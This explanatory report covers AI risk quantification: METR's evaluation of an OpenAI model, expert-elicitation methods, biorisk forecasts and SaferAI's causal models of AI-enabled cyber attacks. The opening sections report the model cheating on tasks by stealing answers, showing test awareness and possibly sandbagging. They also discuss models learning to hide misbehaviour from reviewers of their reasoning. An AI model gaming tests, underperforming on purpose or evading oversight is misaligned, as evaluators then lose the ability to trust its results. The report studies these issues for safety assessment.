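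How a risk calculation should treat cheating depends on the harm. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it could complete weeks of research, although it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. If the danger is that the model will gain unauthorized access, the cheating is itself evidence of the capability. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models mainly on test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

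A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and reported "substantial situational awareness". A model that knows it is in a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately perform worse, which researchers call sandbagging. A model cannot fake a success without cheating, so this awareness mainly makes failures harder to interpret, since a model that fails may have been unable to do the task or chosen not to.

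Evaluators can check whether a model is hiding its intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's reasoning and had avoided training the model to make that reasoning look good, which reduces the pressure to hide intentions. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says outside tests before release cannot settle whether a model has learned this, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

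### Whether lack of capability rules out risk

Safety assessments often rest on the argument that a model cannot do something the harm requires. If neither the attacker nor the AI system can carry out a necessary step of an attack, the probability of success, p, is zero however many attempts are made. Of the arguments available for AI, this is the most similar to saying that a tank holding 100 tonnes of ammonia can only do so much harm, because neither argument requires an estimate of frequency.

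METR has relied on this argument for the danger that AI escapes human control, because it considers capability the more important limit on that risk for current models. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR concluded that further development would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held. It extrapolated the time horizon aggressively to leave a margin. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate it would grow about 2.7-fold in six months, so a model would have to start at least that far below the dangerous level to stay under it. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend and had relied partly on OpenAI's statements.

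The argument relies on the model's failures, so it is weaker if something other than inability could explain them, such as poor tools, short time limits or sandbagging. It also covers only what the test covered. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy suggests that it could not have taken over such a network alone, but a skilled person working with it might have. The argument also does not carry over to new models. OpenAI had rated Sol below its "Critical" level for hacking, which includes the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company "cannot rule out" that level.

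Touzet and colleagues object to treating capability as a measure of risk. They see a capability as a source of risk and a capability score as an input to a risk model, though many developers present the score as the output. Scores leave out who the attackers are, which targets they choose and how a successful attack leads to harm. If an AI system succeeds in 30% of attacks, 10 attempts a year would produce about 3 successful attacks, and 10,000 attempts would produce about 3,000.

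Both positions can be right, because they concern different results. If a model convincingly fails a test, that can rule out one path to harm without any estimate of how often people would try it. If the model passes, the score alone does not show whether the risk is small or large. To get a probability from the score, analysts need a causal risk model, which splits the path to harm into steps. They still disagree about how strongly a test can prove that a model lacks a capability, and the Zero Energy results should lower confidence in long-range claims of inability.

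Passing a capability evaluation does not mean that attacks will follow. AISI, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes that an attacker still has to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold in the network, and avoid or outpace the defenders. The developer's safeguards protect only models that stay on its own servers, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models with hacking abilities like Astra's during 2027.

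## How well expert judgement estimates rare events

Tests of AI systems do not show how many people will attempt an attack or how many deaths a successful attack would cause. Analysts usually estimate these numbers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which specialists state probabilities and an analyst combines them. Engineers have used it for fifty years, so there is a record of how accurate the answers are. But engineers mostly asked experts to fill gaps in a physical model, while in the best-known AI studies experts estimate the risk itself.

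### Why nuclear analysts turned to experts

The Reactor Safety Study, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the American nuclear regulator, was the first full calculation of the risk from nuclear power stations. When it appeared in 1975, American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melting. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that a core melts less than about once in 70 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team estimated about one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, using fault trees and event trees, and relied on judgement where there were no adequate records of component failures or human errors.

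In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis found the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk of nuclear plant accidents, hard to follow and its error ranges greatly understated. The panel could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. According to *Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* (2025), safety specialists have long disputed whether expert judgement can be turned into precise probabilities, though academics now broadly accept such probabilities if they are used with caution.

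The NRC published the final version of its next large study, NUREG-1150, in 1990. The study covered five power stations. For the most uncertain questions, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail, its contractors set up panels of specialists. The panel members practised expressing their beliefs as probabilities, studied the evidence and gave their estimates in separate interviews. The analysts then averaged the estimates, giving each expert equal weight.

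One expert's extreme estimate can strongly affect an average. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute each estimated how often strong shaking from earthquakes would hit reactor sites in the eastern United States. Their average estimates for the same sites differed widely, partly because one of Livermore's specialists expected much stronger shaking than the others and pulled Livermore's average up. A committee that examined the disagreement reported in 1997 that the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical.

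The committee's procedure, known as SSHAC, separates two roles. Proponents argue for their own models at workshops. Evaluators question them, set aside their own preferences and build a distribution that covers the range of views well-informed specialists would hold. The participants don't have to reach a consensus, and evaluators weight an outlying view by the evidence for it.

In these studies, experts supplied inputs to physical models. In a joint European and American programme in the 1990s, specialists estimated how widely a plume spreads (σy in the dispersion formula), and analysts could score their estimates against measurements of tracer gas released outdoors. An error in σy would distort the calculated concentration at a house, but the formula would still limit the gas in the plume to the amount in the tank. An expert who estimates how many people will try to start an epidemic with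 the help of AI has no comparable formula to limit errors and no comparable experiment to check the estimate against.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the most widely tested way of scoring experts. In his classical model, experts answer the questions the analyst cares about and "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In one American study of food poisoning, a seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

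For each question the expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with even odds, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. If N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, and p is the share that should have, then

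T = 2N Σ s ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four bins. T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which analysts read from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the truth and every expert's numbers, and widens it by 10% at each end. If r is the fraction of this interval that a bin covers, the information score is

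I = Σ p ln(p / r)

averaged over the seed questions. An expert who squeezes most of the probability into a small part of the interval gets a high score.

Suppose the interval for a typical question runs from 0 to 100. Expert A answers 10, 40 and 80, and expert B answers 45, 50 and 55. Over ten seed questions, A's ranges contain 9 of the true answers and B's contain 4.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
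| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| T | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.13 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.090 | 0.0032 |
| Weight | 97% | 3% |

Expert B is thirteen times as informative but gets almost no weight, because the calibration score falls much faster than the information score rises. The analyst also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, chosen so that the combined answer scores best on the seed questions. This cut-off would probably exclude B.

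The weights apply to the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the endpoints of their ranges is easier but can produce a range that none of the experts believes. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6.

The score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but they often aren't. If an unexpected event pushes several answers the same way, the score penalizes a well-calibrated expert several times for one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo estimates that in three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. This problem would probably be severe for forecasts of AI benchmark results, since one year of fast AI progress can push most results above an expert's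 ranges.

### The IDEA protocol

Cooke's model does not require experts to talk to one another. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), they talk between two rounds of private estimates. Australian researchers developed the protocol in the early 2010s during a forecasting tournament run by US intelligence.

1. Investigate: each expert reads up on the question and privately writes down a first estimate with reasons.
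2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence, look for errors and check that they understood the question in the same way. They do not have to agree.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second, final estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the final estimates, usually as a simple average.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of research on expert judgements of safety risk, Rae and Alexander (2017) explain that people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, and that asking for the bounds first reduces this anchoring.

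The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence. If an expert gives a best guess of 2%, bounds of 1% and 5%, and 60% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, which gives an estimated 80% range of about 0.7% to 6%. For rare events, this stretching can produce impossible values. If an expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, with bounds of 0.01% and 1% and 50% confidence, stretching the range to 90% makes the lower bound −0.2%. The same calculation on a logarithmic scale gives a range of 0.0007% to 2.6%, with an upper bound nearly 4,000 times the lower one.

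Averaging experts' estimates repeats the Livermore problem. If three experts put a yearly risk at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, their arithmetic mean is 0.37% and their median is 0.1%. Had the lower two said one in a billion, the mean would still be 0.33%, so the highest estimate practically determines it. The median is not obviously better, because it ignores how high the minority's estimates are, and the mean gives the correct expected frequency if each expert is equally likely to be right.

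Whether discussion helps depends on the question. Rae and Alexander note that a group quickly adopts the right answer to a riddle, because everyone recognises it once somebody says it. People can't recognise a correct risk estimate this way, so a confident person with a wrong answer can persuade the others. Sharing information can still correct errors of reasoning, and the private second estimate lets people keep or change their first answer without pressure.

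Some AI researchers have adopted parts of the protocol. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the protocol's four-part questions to reduce overconfidence. Specialists first do simple calibration exercises, and skilled forecasters question them about their reasoning.

### How accurate the answers are

Most individual experts do poorly. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used Cooke's model between 2006 and early 2015. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. An analyst who asks only one specialist, however distinguished, therefore runs a large risk of getting a poor estimate.

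Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether combining experts' answers with Cooke's weights works better than taking a plain average. They set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split, because using the same questions for both would favour the weights. Measured by the product of calibration and information, the weighted answers beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and on calibration alone the weighted answers did slightly worse.

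*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and the weighted answers did better in 42 of the studies. To check whether the good experts were just lucky, the paper also randomly reassigned the answers within each panel. Performance differed far more between experts in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts are consistently better than others.

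The same data suggest that most of the improvement in best guesses does not require seed questions. The usual shortcut, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of Cooke's weighted combination and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions. An analyst therefore gains most by asking for ranges and combining the full distributions. Using seed questions to weight the experts reduces the remaining error by about another 12%.

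This partly reconciles Colson and Cooke with Rae and Alexander, who found no evidence that complicated ways of combining opinions beat simple averaging. Whoever the experts are, the average of their guesses is never further from the truth than the guesses are on average. It is closer when some guesses are too high and others too low, because part of the error cancels. When all the experts err in the same direction, averaging doesn't help, and the analyst can't tell from the answers that this has happened.

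### From seed questions to rare events

Every test above compared experts' estimates with answers that later became known. Analysts use elicitation when they don't expect to learn the answer, so Colson and Cooke could test the weights only on other seed questions. The psychologists Bolger and Rowe object that good performance on seed questions mostly reflects skill at expressing uncertainty, which doesn't necessarily make someone better at the target questions. Cooke replies that his weights reward that very skill and that there is no reason to think experts lose it there.

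Ten seed questions, a common number, also give a rough measure of calibration. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of giving ranges that contain at least 8 of the 10 answers, which would look respectable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

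More seed questions of the usual kind would not show how well experts estimate rare events, because the calibration score reflects whether the truth fell outside an expert's 5% and 95% points but not by how much. Two experts may be equally well calibrated at those points and yet disagree a thousandfold about the chance of an extreme outcome. Directly confirming that events an expert calls one-in-a-thousand happen no more often than about that would take some 3,000 such forecasts, with none of the events occurring.

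Experts also rarely find out whether their estimates of rare events were right. Rae and Alexander argue that people become good at judgements only if they regularly learn how their earlier ones turned out. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but a safety engineer who certifies that a system fails less than once in a million hours will probably never get it. Rae and Alexander think the engineer is really endorsing the design and the care that went into it. Even where feedback exists, it may help only a little. In one study they cite, insurance underwriters, who dealt with death rates at work, judged them only slightly better than lay people did.

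Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where a well-understood local mechanism produces the outcome. A structural engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold, but predicting how governments will respond to climate change takes a different kind of knowledge. By that standard, it makes sense to ask a virologist whether a laboratory method would work. But the yearly risk of an epidemic also depends on how many people would try the method and whether the police would catch them, and those questions are mostly outside a virologist's expertise.

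### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, published the largest survey on this risk, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

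Participants first gave a baseline estimate, then revised it assuming language models had reached each of thirteen capabilities by early 2026. They also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
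| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include keeping model weights private and preventing users from tricking models into giving forbidden help. These estimates are useful because they separate the additional risk from the effect of safeguards. The median expert expected the two measures together to remove almost all of the additional risk. A policymaker can act on that finding without fully believing any one of the figures.

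However, the experts were a small, selected group. About 1,500 people received an invitation, which warned that the survey could take up to 15 hours, and only 3% finished it. The institute recruited partly from AI-biosecurity workshops, whose attendees may be more worried than other biologists. People willing to spend so long on a survey may also differ from other biologists, though nobody knows in which direction.

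Most participants did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

A consistent forecaster should then have moved from the baseline towards the conditional estimate. The institute surveyed a different group after August 2025, and the median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is loose because the second group had a larger share of superforecasters. Still, people may respond differently to a condition in a survey question than to the actual event, in which case the 1.5% is weaker evidence about the risk than it seems.

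### The spread, and a check on accuracy

The median doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. The second survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. A quarter of them put the 2028 risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower. For most of the ammonia accidents, the highest and lowest of the six teams differed by a smaller factor, even in their first estimates. In an earlier tournament by the institute, the biorisk experts' median for human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

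Some of the gap may come from disagreement about past events. The survey counted accidental releases as well as attacks, and specialists still dispute whether a laboratory accident started the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who thinks it did has seen one such event in, say, fifty years, or 2% a year, while someone who thinks it did not may have seen none. Waiting for more evidence won't help much either, because ruling out a yearly risk of 1% at 95% confidence would take about three hundred years without an outbreak.

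As an indirect check, Parry and colleagues asked the same people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with beginners before those results were known. The table shows the share of beginners whom forecasters expected to complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
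| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists did worst, although the trial involved skills they use every day. Perhaps people who mastered a technique long ago forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The more robust finding is that the median in all three groups was too high for both conditions, so averaging the estimates of more experts of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

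Experts have also underestimated AI. The institute's standing panel of experts who forecast AI progress gave a median forecast of 14% for one coding benchmark in 2026, but a model scored 33%. Together with the virology test, this suggests that experts expect AI to improve on tests more slowly than it does, whereas in the trial they expected it to help beginners more than it did. An analyst therefore can't correct expert forecasts by scaling them all by the same factor.

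The trial also provides seed questions, which have known answers and can be used to score experts. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 of them and picked out the 15 best forecasters. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Selecting the best forecasters narrowed the range from a factor of 200 to a factor of about 70, so people who were similarly good at predicting a laboratory trial still disagreed widely about the rare event.

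Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range became much narrower. The narrower range is weak evidence of greater accuracy. The trial gave everyone the same new evidence, which may have improved the forecasts, but people who have seen one another's answers tend to converge whether or not the group is right.

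The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions may be more useful than their totals. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would little more than double the forecast risk. The risk would rise fivefold if beginners posed all of it and the uplift in the trial carried over fully to attacks. If the uplift carries over fully but beginners pose only part of the risk, the answers imply that their share is about a third. Forecasters may also have thought that the laboratory work is only one of several obstacles. An analyst could ask which they meant, and the answer would be a better guide to what to measure next than another yearly total.

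### Plausibility and probability

Miller, the consultant who gave up QRA, thinks experts can judge whether an accident is plausible but not how probable it is. Much of the evidence supports him. The specialists in these surveys know how a virus is made, so they can recognise a sequence of steps that could not work, but they have no experience that would let them tell 0.005% from 1%. Rae and Alexander reach a similar conclusion. They suggest that experts describe the sources of a risk and the strength of the evidence, or that everyone treat the numbers as a way of communicating a judgement. They also warn that an elaborate elicitation makes a figure look more reliable without making it so, and that this false assurance can stop an organisation from noticing a danger.

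Plausibility is too imprecise a measure of risk. Forecasters who put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.005% and at 1% could all call it plausible, but over thirty years the first figure implies a chance of about 1 in 670 and the second about 1 in 4. Few governments would respond to both in the same way.

A decision about a safeguard implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would reliably prevent a $10 billion loss. A company that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the yearly chance of the loss were below 1 in 1,000. Others can challenge that figure only if it is written down. Words such as "unlikely" do not help, because people mean different things by them. Two teams at the ammonia store, for example, gave the same frequency opposite descriptions.

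Miller is right about the totals. A forecast of 0.3% with a middle range of 0.005% to 1% cannot show whether a risk is above or below a legal limit within that range. But a numerical forecast can turn out to be wrong, and people can learn from that. Forecasters predicted that 27% of beginners would succeed with AI. Within months, a trial showed that the figure was 5%, and 26 of the forecasters lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk. The trial could hardly have contradicted them if they had said only that AI might plausibly help beginners.

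## Causal models that combine evaluations, records and judgement

A causal risk model gives each step on the path to harm its own frequency or probability, like the event tree for the ammonia tank, except that the path starts with people who decide to attack. If the yearly risk of an epidemic is forecast at 0.3%, such a model can show how much of that risk comes from the number of attackers and how much from the laboratory work, which the forecast alone does not show. An analyst can take some of the numbers from records, link others to test results, and ask experts for the rest.

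In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, set out a six-step procedure for building such models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It published nine models of cyber attacks alongside the paper.

### From a scenario to an expected loss

SaferAI starts by listing possible attacks as combinations of an actor, a target and a method. For cyber attacks, existing classifications give 560 combinations. One of these classifications, RAND's scale of actors, runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). SaferAI drops implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favours attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to make easier.

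SaferAI models each remaining scenario with the earlier formula for misuse (attempts × probability of success × damage), but splits attempts into the number of groups and the attempts each group makes per year. This four-factor version separates the effect of AI attracting new attackers from the effect of AI letting existing ones work faster.

The probability of success breaks down further into steps drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as initial access (getting into the network), privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's rights) and lateral movement (spreading to other machines). A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would end the attack. If attackers can try two independent ways to complete a step, with chances of success of 0.3 and 0.4, the step succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.58.

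The team then estimates every factor for attackers who have no useful help from AI. It uses government and police figures, security companies' reports and past cases, and an outside expert reviews the result. To test whether this review catches errors, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a reviewer will not notice mistakes he shares with the team.

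SaferAI next picked a measurement of AI capability relevant to each factor. Uplift trials would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date, so it used benchmarks, which anyone can rerun on a new model. It looked at more than 20 and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and the time the fastest human team took on each task measures its difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them.

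Experts connect the benchmark to the causal model. For a given benchmark task, they estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to complete a particular step if that task is the hardest the system can solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, following the IDEA protocol with its two private rounds. Each expert therefore makes 50 estimates for a model with ten factors, giving a range and a reason for each. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

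The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which turns the experts' ranges into a distribution for the total. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between them, since an expert who overrates hackers at one step may overrate them at the others.

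For a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the number of groups, SaferAI fits a curve whose mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert thinks 50 groups most likely but considers anything from 10 to 400 possible, the mean is (10 + 200 + 400) / 6 ≈ 102. The high end of the range has doubled the figure that goes into the expected loss.

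The simulation gives a distribution for the average yearly loss, not the loss in a particular year. Suppose six attacks succeed in a typical year. If 1 success in 100 costs $100 million and the others cost about $1 million each, the average success costs about $2 million. Losses would then be about $6 million in most years and more than $100 million in about 6% of years. SaferAI warns that its method probably underestimates the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommends modelling such extremes separately.

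### How errors multiply

Suppose 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year. An attack has five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is

50 × 4 × 0.5⁵ × $2 million = $12.5 million a year.

The table shows how it changes with the assumptions about the steps.

| Assumption | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
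| Each step succeeds with probability 0.5 | 3.1% | $12.5 million |
| Each step succeeds with probability 0.6 | 7.8% | $31 million |
| Each step succeeds with probability 0.4 | 1.0% | $4 million |
| Half the groups succeed at each step 90% of the time, the other half 10% | 29.5% | $118 million |
| All five steps succeed or fail together | 50% | $200 million |

Few people could claim to know a criminal group's chance of success to within 0.1, yet an error of that size at every step moves the answer from $4 million to $31 million. The errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low, but compound if they are all in the same direction.

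Assuming independence can cause larger errors. In the last two rows, the average group still has a 0.5 chance of passing each step considered alone. But if groups differ in skill, those that pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones, so their chance of passing the second is 0.82. The chance rises to about 0.9 for the remaining steps.

SaferAI tries to account for this by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities is correct if the experts picture a group that has already completed the earlier steps. An expert who pictures an average group every time will answer 0.5 five times and underestimate the loss by a factor of more than nine.

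The method does not link the four main factors to one another. If attacks became more profitable, more groups would presumably attempt them. If the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 also doubled the number of groups, the loss would be $62 million instead of $31 million. Victims who lose more money would spend more on defence, which would reduce the loss, but SaferAI's models hold defences constant.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

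The least familiar part of the method is the link from a test score to an attacker's chance of success. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had tried it earlier on a single step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, criminals send deceptive emails to a large American company, get into its systems, install malware and then steal data or demand a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the criminals would create and install the malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

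In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts looked at five Cybench tasks. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had 15 minutes to give an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

The experts' estimates came to 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. The researchers had invited twenty people, and seven answered every question. They discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

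If nothing else changed, a rise at one step from 25% to between 40% and 65% would multiply the yearly loss by 1.6 to 2.6. If AI gave the same help at five steps with the same starting point, the multiplier would be between 10 and 119, so moderate disagreement about one step becomes very large disagreement about the whole attack.

The study's experts assumed that the criminals had full access to the model, so the figures leave out any effect of the developer's safeguards. Anyone can rerun the benchmark, but the link from the score to the probability rests on estimates that a handful of people made in an afternoon. Solving a hacking puzzle only loosely resembles writing malware for a particular company, and some experts in SaferAI's later workshops said that the benchmark task they saw had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

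### Nine models of cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the full method to nine scenarios and measured the harm from each in dollars per year. The scenarios are phishing by amateurs, theft of data with bought passwords, the sale of access to hacked networks, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by a state.

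The team calculated the loss at three levels: without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached gave estimates for ransomware against small companies. Language models acting as experts gave the estimates for the other scenarios.

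The AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss from phishing by amateurs rose most in relative terms, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personal emails and gathering information about their recipients. An AI that solved both benchmarks raised the losses considerably further.

The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The fall was also partly an artefact of the calculation, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, if the baseline for the number of groups is 10 to 400 with a best guess of 50, and a simulated expert answers 40 to 80 with a best guess of 60, the best guess rises by a fifth but the mean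 falls from 102 to 60. A model can therefore show AI reducing the risk even when the estimator expected an increase.

To find what drives the change, the researchers calculated each factor's share of it. Because the model multiplies its factors, a factor's share is the logarithm of the multiple by which it rose, divided by the sum of these logarithms for all the factors. If AI multiplied the number of groups by 1.5, the probability of success by 3 and the damage by 1.2, the loss would rise 5.4-fold. The probability would account for 65% of that rise, the number of groups for 24% and the damage for 11%.

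No single factor was the main driver in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the main driver, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit it. AI tended to help most with three steps of an attack, which were gaining access, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this also varied by scenario.

In the scenario with human experts, attackers on small companies who don't use AI are more likely to fail at gaining administrator rights than at spreading through the network. With 2025 AI, they are more likely to fail at spreading through the network. The estimated risk also depends much more on the BountyBench score than on the Cybench score, perhaps because BountyBench uses real software flaws, which give experts better evidence about real attacks. Defenders and benchmark designers could use findings like these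 even if the total risk estimate is wrong.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average ought to have given wide ranges. Some did, but others were as confident as everyone else. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

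Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Comparisons within a model should be more reliable than its total, because an error in the baseline affects both sides of the comparison. However, the artefact in the ranges shows that comparisons can also mislead.

### AI models as simulated experts

The nine models required thousands of estimates, far more than the team could get from people. The team therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented profiles, including a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each estimate, Claude analysed the benchmark task, proposed a range, checked itself for overconfidence and considered whether the answer was realistic. A human expert then looked through all the values for implausible ones.

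SaferAI ran four tests of this procedure. The first three checked whether the simulated experts could tell from descriptions which Cybench tasks had taken people longest, whether they expected more help from AI that could solve harder tasks, and whether their answers changed sensibly with stronger attackers or better defences. They did well in all three. In the fourth, they closely matched one of two groups of human experts.

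On the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' actual estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

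Agreement of this kind shows that a language model can imitate experts, but not that its estimates are right. In the laboratory trial with beginners, the human forecasters' medians were all too high, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have been too high as well. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did. This could be because the answer is clear, or because all five were profiles of one language model, with the same training data and probably the same mistakes. They sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions said that it could also solve all the easier ones.

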